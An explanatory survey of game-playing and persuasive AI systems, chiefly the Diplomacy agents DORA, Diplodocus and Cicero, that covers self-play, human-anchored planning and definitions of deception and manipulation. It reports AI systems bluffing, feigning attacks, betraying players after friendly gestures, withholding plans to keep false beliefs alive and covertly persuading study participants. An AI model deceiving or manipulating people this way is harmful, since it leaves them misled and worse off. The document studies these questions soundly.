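# Narrow AI tasks whose variables include human beliefs and behavior

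## What it means for a task to contain people

Many AI systems have one narrow job, such as playing a board game, negotiating a sale, choosing the next video or setting the price of petrol. Such a system has a *bounded objective*, a goal defined entirely by the outcome of one limited task, like the score of a game. In some of these tasks, the outcome depends on what people believe and then do, rather than only on the state of a board or a machine.

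Chess and Diplomacy, which both have a board, fixed rules and a score, show the difference. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) points out that communication has no value in chess, Go or poker. A chess player can win without speaking, even if the opponent trusts nobody. In Diplomacy, seven players each play a European power before the First World War, and the first to control 18 of the map's 34 supply centers wins. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), every unit has the same strength. An army that attacks a defended province alone fails, but an army supported by one other unit counts as two and pushes out an unsupported defender. Each power starts with only three or four units, so it often needs support from another player's units. Players negotiate in private before every turn, then write their orders in secret and reveal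 them together, and their promises are not binding.

The Diplomacy rulebook gives a small example. The Russian player tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, so Germany orders an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin. The Russian army stays, and neither German unit can move. The German player's belief about Prussia was as much a part of the position as the Russian army there, because it led the player to waste two orders.

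### How a system learns from reward

Engineers build many narrow systems with *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error towards higher reward. The *state* is the situation the system faces, such as the marks on the grid in noughts and crosses. An *action* is something the system can do, such as filling an empty square. The *reward* is a number that training is meant to maximize, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or a draw. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes that rule.

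One simple method keeps a table with an estimated chance of winning from every position, starting at 0.5 wherever the game is still open. The learner mostly picks the move that leads to the highest-rated position, and now and then tries another at random. After each ordinary move it shifts the rating of the earlier position a little towards the rating of the later one:

V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + α × [V(later) − V(earlier)]

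With a step size α of 0.1, a position rated 0.5 rises to 0.54 if it led to one rated 0.9. Over many games, these updates carry the wins and losses at the end of play back to the ratings of the opening moves.

The finished policy fits whoever the learner practised against, even though nothing in that table describes the opponent. If the opponent never looked more than one move ahead, the learner ends up setting traps that take several moves to close, because those positions kept ending in wins. A system can therefore exploit a person's habits without containing an identifiable representation of the person, which complicates any plan to make systems safe by leaving such representations out.

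Most commercial tasks give reward repeatedly instead of once at the end. The system then maximizes the expected value of a sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, while at γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away still counts for more than a third of its value. This setting matters a good deal to the people the system affects. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) observes that no recommender system can get a user addicted in a single step, whereas a capable one that optimizes over many steps could do so gradually.

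*Self-play* means training a system against copies of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, include past versions among the copies and credit the method with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. It works especially well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other side's loss. If such a game is finite and favours neither side, certain self-play algorithms converge on a policy that no opponent can beat on average. This holds even for opponents who play very differently from the copies, so the system doesn't need to train against humans. Bakhtin and colleagues stress that the guarantee disappears once a game involves cooperation. A policy that works among copies may violate the expectations of human allies, who can then support other players.

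### Three ways people enter a task

People may enter a task as opponents or partners whose behavior the system has to predict. Such tasks are where a *human model*, meaning any part of a system that predicts what people believe, want or will do, is usually found. A Diplomacy agent needs one to judge whether the Russian army will really leave Prussia. A program playing a cooking game with a stranger needs one to predict which ingredient the stranger will fetch. Bad predictions in these tasks mostly just lower the system's score.

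Other tasks aim to change a person's beliefs or behavior. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind from Google DeepMind. Participants rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted for at least five exchanges with the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had covert instructions to argue for one side, and rated their belief again. A comparison group read information cards that were also slanted, so the experiment measured what the conversation added to the effect of one-sided reading. A campaign or a sales department would want to maximize much the same effect.

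A task can also contain people as part of an environment that reacts to the system. A pricing program may never talk to anyone, but customers stay or leave and rivals set their own prices, so today's price affects tomorrow's data. Zhang and colleagues note that if the rivals are also learning, the same action stops having the same effect, which makes the environment unstable for each learner. Carroll and colleagues add that people work out how a deployed system behaves and change their behavior to get what they want from it. Engineers may respond with a system that accounts for these changes, but such a system can end up steering people whose behavior it was only meant to predict.

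These roles overlap in practice. A bargaining agent has to guess the other side's limit and also shift what the other side will accept. It also isn't always clear from a task's description whether the task involves people. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), who worry in *Thoughts on Human Models* that modelling people is close to manipulating them, give the example of an advanced AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. This task is hard even to specify without some model of the people who will ride the trains, though it looks like pure engineering.

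### Two meanings of "safe"

Calling a narrow system safe may mean that it does not act outside its task, as with a chess program that can only output legal moves. It may also mean that the system does not harm the people inside the task, such as the opponent in a chess game or a shopper looking at a price. In chess, a program that is safe in the first sense is almost always safe in the second, because it can do little to its opponent besides win. A persuasive chatbot, however, can do nothing but output text and still leave someone poorer. Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation as a kind of negative side effect on people's mental states. Confining a system's actions to its task does little to prevent side effects of that kind.

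When a task changes what people believe, those beliefs can affect what they do after it ends. The usual case for bounded objectives considers only the system's own actions outside the task. If all of a system's reward comes from the score of one game or the margin on one sale, acting on the wider world earns it nothing, so training should not tend to produce such action. This seems right about the system's actions, but it leaves out the effects of the beliefs it changes. The German player's mistake about Prussia ends when the orders are read out, but someone who has come to think that a poor investment is sound may later act on that belief or repeat it to a relative.

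Akbulut and colleagues appear to have taken this seriously in their own laboratory. Their participants faced a decision with real money after the conversation, and before leaving they all completed a debriefing with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory comprehension quiz. Shops and social networks do not generally debrief their customers. Whether a bounded objective stays safe when its domain is made of human minds depends on how much such systems change what people think and do, how long the changes last, and how far they spread.

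### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

*Persuasion*, the broadest of the three words, means getting someone to believe something they did not believe before or do something they had not planned to do. It includes both a doctor explaining a test result and a swindler deceiving someone.

*Deception* means causing a false belief in someone because the belief serves the deceiver's end. With people, "because" refers to what the liar wanted, but it is far from clear that a poker program wants anything. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines deception by patterns of behavior. A system deceives if it systematically produces false beliefs as a means to some result other than the truth, whether or not it literally has beliefs and goals. Several of the paper's examples are narrow game-playing systems. Pluribus, a poker program, bluffed human players into folding.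 AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, learned to distract opponents by sending troops towards a place it was not going to attack.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also titled *AI Deception*, turn the idea into checkable conditions. A sender emits a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action brings the sender an actual or potential gain, the action is reasonable given the belief, and the belief doesn't match the sender's own. The Prussian lie meets all three conditions, since Russia profited from Germany's wasted turn, Germany's orders made sense for someone who expected an empty province, and Russia knew the province would not be empty. A chatbot that invents a book title is normally hallucinating rather than deceiving, because it gains nothing from what the reader does next. Hallucination is a defect of capability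 and has different remedies. The third condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the definition, which is meant to do without mental states, because it compares the receiver's belief with the sender's.

Contrary to both surveys, Carroll and colleagues report that earlier writers broadly agree that deception requires an intention to mislead. The dispute may matter less for trained systems than it seems to. We can say that training strengthened a behavior because the false beliefs it produced raised the reward, without assuming that the system has a mind. Requiring this causal link also excludes accidents, such as a system misleading somebody once while trying actions at random.

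There is much less agreement about *manipulation*. The word broadly means influence that is hidden from a person or bypasses their judgment, but writers differ over which of these matters. Akbulut and colleagues focus on judgment, defining manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, which bypasses or weakens someone's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Carroll and colleagues sort existing definitions by four ingredients (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), find problems with every one, and treat covertness as the most likely requirement. Influence that people know about is persuasion if they meaningfully agree to it and coercion if they don't.

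Neither test gives a clear answer in every case. A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet bypasses reasoning and adds no information, but it is not obviously manipulation. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a flight can manipulate them by listing recent plane crashes, all of them real. Both papers class deception as a special case of manipulation. A poker bluff is plainly deception, so it would count as manipulation too, which is odd because all the players sat down expecting bluffs.

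Influence alone is not harm on any of these accounts. If it were, almost any system in contact with people would be harmful. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises. Its purpose is to change what the student believes about maths, and a student can knowingly ask for that influence. Whether influence wrongs anyone is more contested in other cases. For example, changing the default answer on an organ donor form greatly increases registrations, mostly through inertia.

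Showing harm requires comparing how a person fared with how they would have fared without the influence. The person's starting point is the wrong baseline because people change anyway, and many of those changes are good, such as learning the news. Someone must also decide what "better off" means, which is manageable for maths but politically fraught for opinions about immigration.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish *process harm*, which lies in the manipulative attempt itself, whether or not it works, from *outcome harm*, which arises only if the person's belief or behavior shifts against their own interest. The European Union's AI Act mainly addresses outcomes, and bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, the DeepMind team measured how often the model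 used manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behavior changed. The frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict the amount of change. This makes it difficult to certify a system from its transcripts, because a model that uses few recognizable tactics may still influence people strongly.

The evidence on bounded objectives comes from nine kinds of system. Those that play games with people are Diplomacy agents that never speak, the Diplomacy agent Cicero, which negotiates in English, and partners for the cooperative games Overcooked and Hanabi. Bargaining agents, recommender systems and language models trained to persuade deal with people one at a time. The rest work in markets, where trading agents have learned to place misleading orders and pricing agents have learned to keep prices high, in simulation and perhaps at real petrol stations. As remedies, researchers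 have proposed building systems without models of people and removing the incentive to influence people.

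## Diplomacy without conversation: why a planner needs a model of human play

In no-press Diplomacy, players may not send messages. The armies, fleets and supply centers are the same as in the ordinary game, but a player who wants an ally has to show it through orders, for example by supporting a neighbor's unit that nobody is attacking. Researchers use this version to study planning among people without also having to build an agent that can use language. Even in this version, an agent that learned only from games against itself did much worse alongside other kinds of players than its skill in a two-player version would suggest.

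### Where self-play is enough

The unbeatable policies that self-play can find in chess or two-player poker come from a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock, paper, scissors, both players pick each option with equal probability. In games like these, an opponent who departs from the equilibrium can't gain by it, and whatever they lose goes to the player who stays. A game may have several equilibria, but it doesn't matter which one self-play finds, because they are all worth the same to each side and a player who follows one is safe against an opponent who follows another.

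How the other players behave matters a great deal when players gain from cooperating. Two cars that meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Each convention is an equilibrium, but a driver who has learned one crashes among drivers who have learned the other. Practicing against copies of itself only ensures that a planner agrees with those copies.

Diplomacy is full of such choices. Two allies who attack a province must settle which unit moves and which supports, and the support order fails unless it matches the ally's move exactly. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, point out that either choice can be stable among players who share it, while an outsider who makes the other choice will do poorly. More computing power doesn't help an agent find the convention people use, because nothing in the rules favors it. Language is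 the extreme case, since two copies of an agent could develop a good code for making plans together that would almost certainly not be English.

The number of players seems to matter less than whether they need each other. Self-play also reached superhuman performance in six-player poker. Bakhtin and colleagues, in their paper on the English-speaking agent Cicero, suggest it may have worked there because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

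### DORA, trained without human games

The 2021 team built DORA, an agent that learned no-press Diplomacy from the rules alone. An action consists of one order for each of a player's units, so a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn. One neural network proposes a shortlist of plausible actions for each player, and another estimates how well each player will do from a given position. On every turn of a training game, DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the shortlisted actions, plays it, and later trains both networks on the result. It also tries small changes to its better actions, such as new orders for a few neighboring units, and adds a modified action to the shortlist if it does better than the current equilibrium.

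The team first tested the method on France against Austria, a popular two-player variant on the full map. Top players of the variant could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the 26 games that counted. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 78% across both sides after a correction for luck. But a second program that the team trained only to exploit DORA won about 90% of its games. The theoretical guarantee applies only once the learning process is complete, which nobody can achieve in a game this large, so "superhuman" here means only that strong players did not find DORA's weaknesses.

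Seven equally skilled players would each average one seventh of the score, or 14.3%. A single seven-player DORA scored 11% among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent that plans on top of networks trained on human games. A single SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORA was therefore a capable player, but its strength depended on the other players sharing its conventions. Even DORAs from two training runs with different random seeds did badly in each other's games: one scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% in the reverse test. When Bakhtin and colleagues instead started with networks trained on human games and improved them by a similar method, their agent scored 36% among six SearchBots.

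These opponents were all programs. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a later tournament in which a retrained DORA played against people. DORA averaged 13%, close to an equal share but half of what the best agents achieved. An expert who reviewed some of its games without knowing which agent had played them thought it misjudged what people were likely to do. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia would not attack. It also made no allowance for vindictive players, who will hurt an enemy even when another move would serve them better.

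### Why copying people is not enough either

One remedy is to train a network on records of human games to predict how likely a human is to choose each action, then have a program play according to those probabilities. This method, *behavioral cloning*, preserves human conventions. However, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that in games that require complex planning, it tends to produce players much weaker than the experts they copy.

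A result from chess suggests why. The Maia networks imitate online players of a given rating, and the one trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 appears to play below that level in all but the fastest games, where people have little time to plan and rely more on intuition. The network seems to have learned its players' intuition but not their ability to calculate in an unfamiliar position.

Another option is to start self-play from the imitation network, but this preserves the conventions only partly. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, agents trained this way without further constraint drift away from human play as training continues.

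### piKL step by step

Jacob and colleagues combined imitation with planning in an algorithm called piKL. The imitation network supplies an *anchor policy*, a policy learned by imitating people, and the planner incurs a penalty for leaving it. piKL models every player, including the agent itself, as maximizing

expected value − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's policy, τ is the anchor, and λ is the weight of the penalty. At λ = 0 only the value counts, and at a very large λ the player just follows the anchor.

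The *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a) / τ(a)]

The sum runs over all actions a. Suppose that people choose the first of two actions 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, so the anchor is (0.9, 0.1). The divergence is 0 for a policy with the same probabilities, 0.11 for always playing the first action, 0.51 for an even split, and 2.30 for always playing the second action. The penalty is largest when a policy often plays actions that people rarely choose, and it is infinite if the policy ever plays an action to which the anchor gives zero probability.

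If we hold the other players' behavior fixed, the best policy has a simple form:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Q(a) is the expected value of action a, and ∝ means that we divide the results by their total so that they add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, so Q(a) − λ × ln[π(a)/τ(a)] must be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives the rule.

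If the first action in the example is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, then at λ = 1 their weights are 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and 0.1 × e¹ = 0.27. The second action's probability is therefore 0.27/1.17, or 23%.

| λ | Weight of first action | Weight of second action | Probability of second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 14.8 | 94% |

The two actions are equally likely when λ is about 0.46. If the anchor gives all actions the same probability, the rule reduces to a standard economic model of imperfect decision-makers, in which a mistake becomes exponentially less likely as the payoff it loses increases.

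In a real game, Q depends on what everyone else does, and their best policies depend on everyone else's in turn. The planner therefore works in rounds:

1. It samples up to 30 of the likeliest actions for each player from the imitation network.
2. It computes Q for each action against the other players' current policies, using a value network to judge the positions that would result.
3. It applies the update rule to every player.
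4. It averages the new policies with those of earlier rounds and returns to step 2.

The averages approach an equilibrium in which every player does as well as possible after subtracting a penalty for deviating from the anchor. Cicero uses the same procedure, but its anchor also depends on the conversation.

Jacob and colleagues tested the planner on 226 human games of no-press Diplomacy. At λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much as that network when playing against six copies of it. At λ = 0.001, it beat planners with no anchor by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. The penalty isn't part of the score, but it helped because the opponents in this test were imitations of people, and a planner that expected human-like play predicted them better. By comparison, DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

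### Chess and Go

Chess and Go don't require allies, so they provide a narrower test of whether planning improves a prediction of what people will do. Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores lines of play from the current position, favoring moves that have turned out well and moves that the policy network rates as likely. This search already works roughly like a KL penalty, with one of its constants acting as λ.

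They added a short search of 50 trial lines to the Maia networks and counted how often the program's top choice matched the human's move. For players rated around 1100, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 51.3% at the best setting. For players rated around 1900 it rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, and for Go professionals from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but the searching versions also won more than 85% of their games against the plain networks. When the search gave too little weight to human habits, its predictions got worse, and accuracy for the 1100 group fell to 47.4% at the weakest setting.

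Better imitation has since overtaken these figures, and for ordinary players, better networks have improved accuracy more than search has. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% for Maia-3, which doesn't search. On the same test, the best earlier model, Allie, reached 55.9% with search and 55.7% without, and the original Maia networks reached 51.6%.

Search still helps predict the moves of the strongest players. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, left Maia-3 unchanged, used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate its 16 most likely moves, and trained a small network to adjust the probabilities. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Much of this gain could have come from the extra training data, so Carlson also compared two smaller versions that differed only in whether they received the engine's evaluations. The evaluations cut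 the prediction error by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. They helped most when the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake that the human had avoided.

The chess data cannot show whether search would help with weaker players, because Carlson supplied no evaluations for players rated below 2500. In Go, the same method helped with professionals but made almost no difference for strong amateurs. For professionals, the gain was about the same in 2014 and 2015, before they could study with superhuman programs, as in 2025. This suggests that the search captures people's own calculation rather than moves they memorized from a computer. A model of human play seems to need more planning when the players themselves plan more.

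### Diplodocus and its tournament

Using a single λ assumes that all players are equally attached to habit. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a probability distribution in an algorithm called DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). In each round of planning, the algorithm draws a λ for every player and then applies the same kind of update. If one action's expected score is five percentage points higher than another's, the update multiplies its relative probability by 1.6 at λ = 0.1 and by 148 at λ = 0.01. A player with the higher λ therefore mostly follows habit, while one with the lower λ usually chooses the higher-scoring action. Drawing λ from a distribution keeps some probability on habitual moves that score worse, which a single low λ would almost rule out.

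Their agent, Diplodocus, learned by self-play much as DORA did, but it chose actions using DiL-piKL with a fixed human anchor. Its value network therefore learned what a position is worth when competent, human-like players continue from it. One version, Diplodocus-Low, trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and the other, Diplodocus-High, with 0.01 and 0.1.

After the first turn, Diplodocus predicts play by modeling all players as drawing λ from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, but it chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001. The other players in its model still expect it to play like an ordinary member of the population. The agent thus plans, in a small way, around what people believe about it, although it never sends a message.

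The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The people knew that one of the seven players was a program but not which. They had five minutes per turn, and the organizers paid them by the hour rather than by result, to discourage collusion. Four agents played 50 games each. They were the two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and BRBot, which had learned the best response to a model that only imitated human play.

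| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks cover everyone with at least five games and use Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opposition and the power each player was assigned. The margins are one standard error. The best-ranked human averaged 25% with a margin of 6% over 13 games, so Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament does not establish that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The margins also leave it unclear whether Diplodocus is better than BRBot. In a larger test against other programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, while BRBot scored 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot suffers because its model of people, an imitation policy, blunders more often than people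 do, so BRBot learns to rely on mistakes that its opponents don't make.

Three Diplomacy experts also reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which was which. Each chose one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest and one as the partner they would most like to have, but they disagreed sharply on the details. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another called it very weak because it kept abandoning its own position for questionable ventures. The experts' shared preference for the Diplodocus agents is only weak evidence that anchoring makes an agent easier to work with, because it comes from three people who reviewed 28 games each.

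### What the anchor does and does not secure

The anchor solves the problem of conventions by giving the planner information that self-play cannot provide, namely which of the many possible ways to cooperate people actually use. It does much less to keep the agent's own behavior human.

The update rule shows how small an advantage can lead the agent to choose an action that people almost never choose. An unusual action becomes as likely as a common one when its advantage in value equals λ times the logarithm of the ratio between their anchor probabilities. Suppose people choose one action a million times as often as another. At λ = 0.1, the rare action would have to be worth 1.4 more than the common one, which is impossible when the best score in the game is 1. At λ = 0.0001, the value that Diplodocus uses for its own moves, an advantage of 0.0014 is enough, provided the rare action makes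 the shortlist.

Diplodocus's play did surprise people. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) records the recollections of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. As Germany, traditionally a land power, Diplodocus built mainly fleets and left its western border weak. Most French players didn't attack, because they saw no threat in a German navy. In another game, it gave up all of its home territory, England, and so could not build new units, but it later retook England and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra has since adopted a milder form of this approach, but regards the full German opening as too much of a gamble on one ally.

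A higher λ would hold an agent closer to its anchor, but even that may be unreliable for more capable systems. Developers of language models use a similar KL penalty to keep a model near a version that only predicts text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue from theory that such a penalty stops reliably constraining an advanced agent when the anchor is a prediction of what a trusted person would do. An uncertain predictor must assign some probability to many actions, including ones the person would never take, and an agent can choose those actions while staying close to the anchor. Cohen and colleagues thought the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the failure in full, though an experiment with a language model gave the theory some support.

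Even perfect imitation would not make an agent honest. In one of Zijlstra's games, Diplodocus played Italy and he played Austria. It moved into one of his home centers early, which players usually take as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his. These support orders had no tactical use and looked like an offer of friendship. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left himself a little open, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

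We can't tell from a single game whether this was deception. The friendly orders certainly produced a false belief, and Diplodocus benefited from it. But Diplodocus makes a new plan every turn, and one of the expert reviewers complained that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances each time. It may have supported Zijlstra because cooperation was the better course at the time, and attacked only when he left an opening. Or the value network may have learned that reassured neighbors are worth more than wary ones, in which case the reassurance had a purpose.

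In either case, the anchor gave little protection. Human Diplomacy players make friendly gestures and then betray each other, so both kinds of order are common in the data, and the KL penalty depends only on how common an action is. The planning step then multiplies each action's probability by exp(Q/λ). This makes human blunders less likely, because they lose points, but it also makes betrayals more likely whenever they win points.

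## Cicero, the Diplomacy agent that negotiates in English

Diplodocus could reassure a neighbor only through its orders, so nobody can be sure what those orders meant. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays the full game and negotiates in English, so researchers can compare its promises with its moves. Bakhtin and colleagues, who built Cicero, describe it as largely honest, while Park and colleagues call it an expert liar in *AI Deception*. Much of the disagreement depends on how Cicero produces a message and what happens to its plan afterwards.

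### One message, step by step

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the system with a game in which Cicero plays Austria. Cicero has asked Italy to support an Austrian army into Bohemia. The Italian player has asked for support into Bulgaria in return, and Cicero has to answer.

Cicero begins by predicting what everyone will do. An imitation network supplies the anchor policy, based on the board, the recent orders and Cicero's own conversations. piKL then shifts that policy towards actions that score well. Because conversations are private, Cicero runs this planning separately for each of the other six players. Otherwise it might predict that France will respond to a deal that only Austria and Italy know about. It then combines the six predictions and chooses its own best action.

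Without the planner, Cicero would be easy to fool. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) give an example from the same project in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. The imitation network, playing England, put about 94% probability on sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the network now put 85% on Belgium, because in human games such thanks usually follow a real agreement. Cicero has no separate lie detector, but its planner allows for the possibility that a player would gain by breaking their word, and it rejects moves that would be bad for Cicero, whatever the conversation suggests.

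Next, Cicero chooses an *intent*, a set of planned actions for itself and for the person it is writing to. In the example, the intent includes an Austrian move from Vienna to Bohemia with Italian support. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, further trained on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games, uses the intent, the board and the conversations to write candidate messages. The model also receives a player rating, which the team set to the highest level so that it would imitate better players. The reply to Italy begins "Sure thing!" and says that the army in Serbia has orders to support Italy's move from Greece to Bulgaria.

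The candidate messages then go through several filters. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and together they rejected 53% of the candidates in Cicero's games against people. Another filter estimates how likely Cicero's planned action looks before and after a message, and drops the message if it makes the action look clearly less likely. This should remove messages that contradict the plan, but in a small test it caught only 65% of 20 contradictions. A final filter, which matters more for the dispute about honesty, estimates how the message would affect Cicero's expected score.

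### How the human messages got their intents

To learn to write from an intent, the language model needed examples of messages paired with intents. The records of human games contain messages and orders, but they don't show what a player intended when writing a message. The orders at the end of the turn are a poor substitute, because some players lied and others changed their plans. If a player wrote "I'll leave Prussia" and then stayed, the model would learn to write those words when it planned to stay.

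The team therefore trained a separate model to infer orders from a conversation, after removing the turns in which a player had probably lied. The researchers estimated how likely each turn was to be followed by a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next one, and removed the 5% with the highest scores. The model labeled each message without access to anything that came later. The team also added two invented lines in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders, so that the model would treat the conversation as settled. On 194 messages that the researchers had labeled by hand, the inferred orders matched the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for the simplest version. Removing the probable lies accounted for the last four percentage points of this improvement.

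Only the labeling model learned from the truthful subset, so *AI Deception* isn't quite right when it says Cicero was trained on truthful data. The language model that writes Cicero's messages learned from both honest and dishonest players. A lie about leaving Prussia would ideally be labeled "leaves Prussia", because that is what the words convey. Training on such labels taught the model to write messages that fit an intent, whether or not the intent was real. Cicero's honesty therefore depends on which intent the planner supplies.

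### Speaking from the current plan

Cicero's half of the intent is always the action it currently plans to play. The developers could have supplied a false plan instead, and the language model would probably have written a convincing lie. Bakhtin and colleagues say that using the real plan maximizes honesty and makes it easier to coordinate, but it also risks revealing an attack to its victim. Messages were sometimes odd when the plan was hostile, because people rarely announce their attacks, so the model had few examples to learn from.

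Cicero's planner chooses moves only for the current turn. An imitation model supplies the moves for later turns, partly to save time. So if Cicero writes about what it will do next year, it is writing what a good human player might say in that position rather than describing a plan it has calculated.

For the recipient's half of the intent, Cicero considers actions that are reasonably likely under both its prediction of the recipient's play and a model of what people would propose at that point in the conversation. An action is reasonably likely if it is at least a tenth as probable as the most likely one. From these actions, Cicero picks the one that maximizes its own expected score.

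Suppose both models give three possible Italian actions probabilities of 50%, 20% and 4%, and these actions would give Austria expected scores of 0.15, 0.18 and 0.25. The third is best for Austria but falls below the 5% cutoff, so Cicero proposes the second. Italy may well benefit too, since the planner predicts that players will favor actions that help them. But among actions above the cutoff, the size of Italy's benefit doesn't affect which one Cicero proposes.

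### How a sincere promise gets broken

Cicero makes a new plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest one. It may promise support to Italy, then receive an offer from Turkey and switch to a plan that leaves Italy without support. The promise matched Cicero's plan when it was sent, but nothing requires Cicero to tell Italy that the plan has changed.

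An earlier promise has some influence on the new plan because the anchor policy depends on the conversation. For its own moves, Cicero uses a penalty weight λ of 0.003. If the network assigns keeping a promise 100 times the probability of breaking it, breaking it becomes the better choice once it adds more than 0.003 × ln(100), or about 0.014, to Cicero's expected score. That is about a tenth of the average player's score of 0.143. The penalty pulls Cicero towards human-like play much more strongly than Diplodocus's did, but it is still small compared with what a successful betrayal can gain.

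This flexibility also lets Cicero adjust its moves to other players' replies, which an agent that always kept to its first plan could not do. In one of Bakhtin and colleagues' examples, Cicero plays France and proposes that England end their war. If England agrees and asks France to withdraw a fleet, Cicero predicts an English retreat with 85% probability and withdraws the fleet. If England replies angrily, Cicero expects an attack and attacks first. If England agrees but demands that France also pull its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet and leaves the armies where they can defend.

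Cicero's games against people had five-minute negotiation periods, which made it harder to keep its messages to different players consistent. Brown and colleagues used a separate machine for the conversation with each player, and another to update the orders. A new message from a player interrupted only the machine writing to that player. A message to one player could therefore rest on slightly outdated information about the others, and two players could receive messages based on different plans.

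### Leaving things out

In the final filter, Cicero predicts how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidate messages and calculates the value of its own planned action given that response. If the values for the best and worst messages differ enough, it drops the worst three messages and chooses at random from the rest. The team set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time.

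Suppose Cicero plays Russia in the rulebook's Prussian example and plans to keep its army in Prussia, while Germany assumes the army will leave. A message revealing the plan would let Germany use its two units better, so the filter would probably block it, but it might allow a message about Sweden. Germany would still wrongly expect the army to leave, and Russia would benefit, although Cicero had written nothing untrue. Brown and colleagues defend this discretion by comparing it to rock, paper, scissors, where no sensible player announces a plan to play rock.

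At this step, a message's chance of being sent depends directly on how it would change another person's behavior. The effect is fairly mild because the filter removes a few bad candidates instead of searching for the best one. A version that generated thousands of messages and sent the highest-scoring one would be much more likely to mislead, and a filter that misses a third of contradictions might not prevent that. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their way of steering a conversation could also be used to defraud someone, though Cicero uses it only for plans in a board game.

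The same kind of calculation can help the person receiving a proposal. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model from Cicero to flag proposals that are likely deceptive.

### The 2022 league

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. It averaged 25.8% of the score, while its opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It came second among the 19 participants who had played at least five games, behind a person who averaged 35% over 11 games. Cicero was a strong player in this league, but the results don't show that it was better than the best people.

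The website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that these games included an AI. The team wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and worried that people would treat a known program differently. In an earlier experiment without messages, some players had tried to find the agent so they could attack it. After one league game, a player said they suspected that one of Cicero's accounts was a bot, but no message during play suggested that anyone had noticed. The team disclosed Cicero's participation after the study ended.

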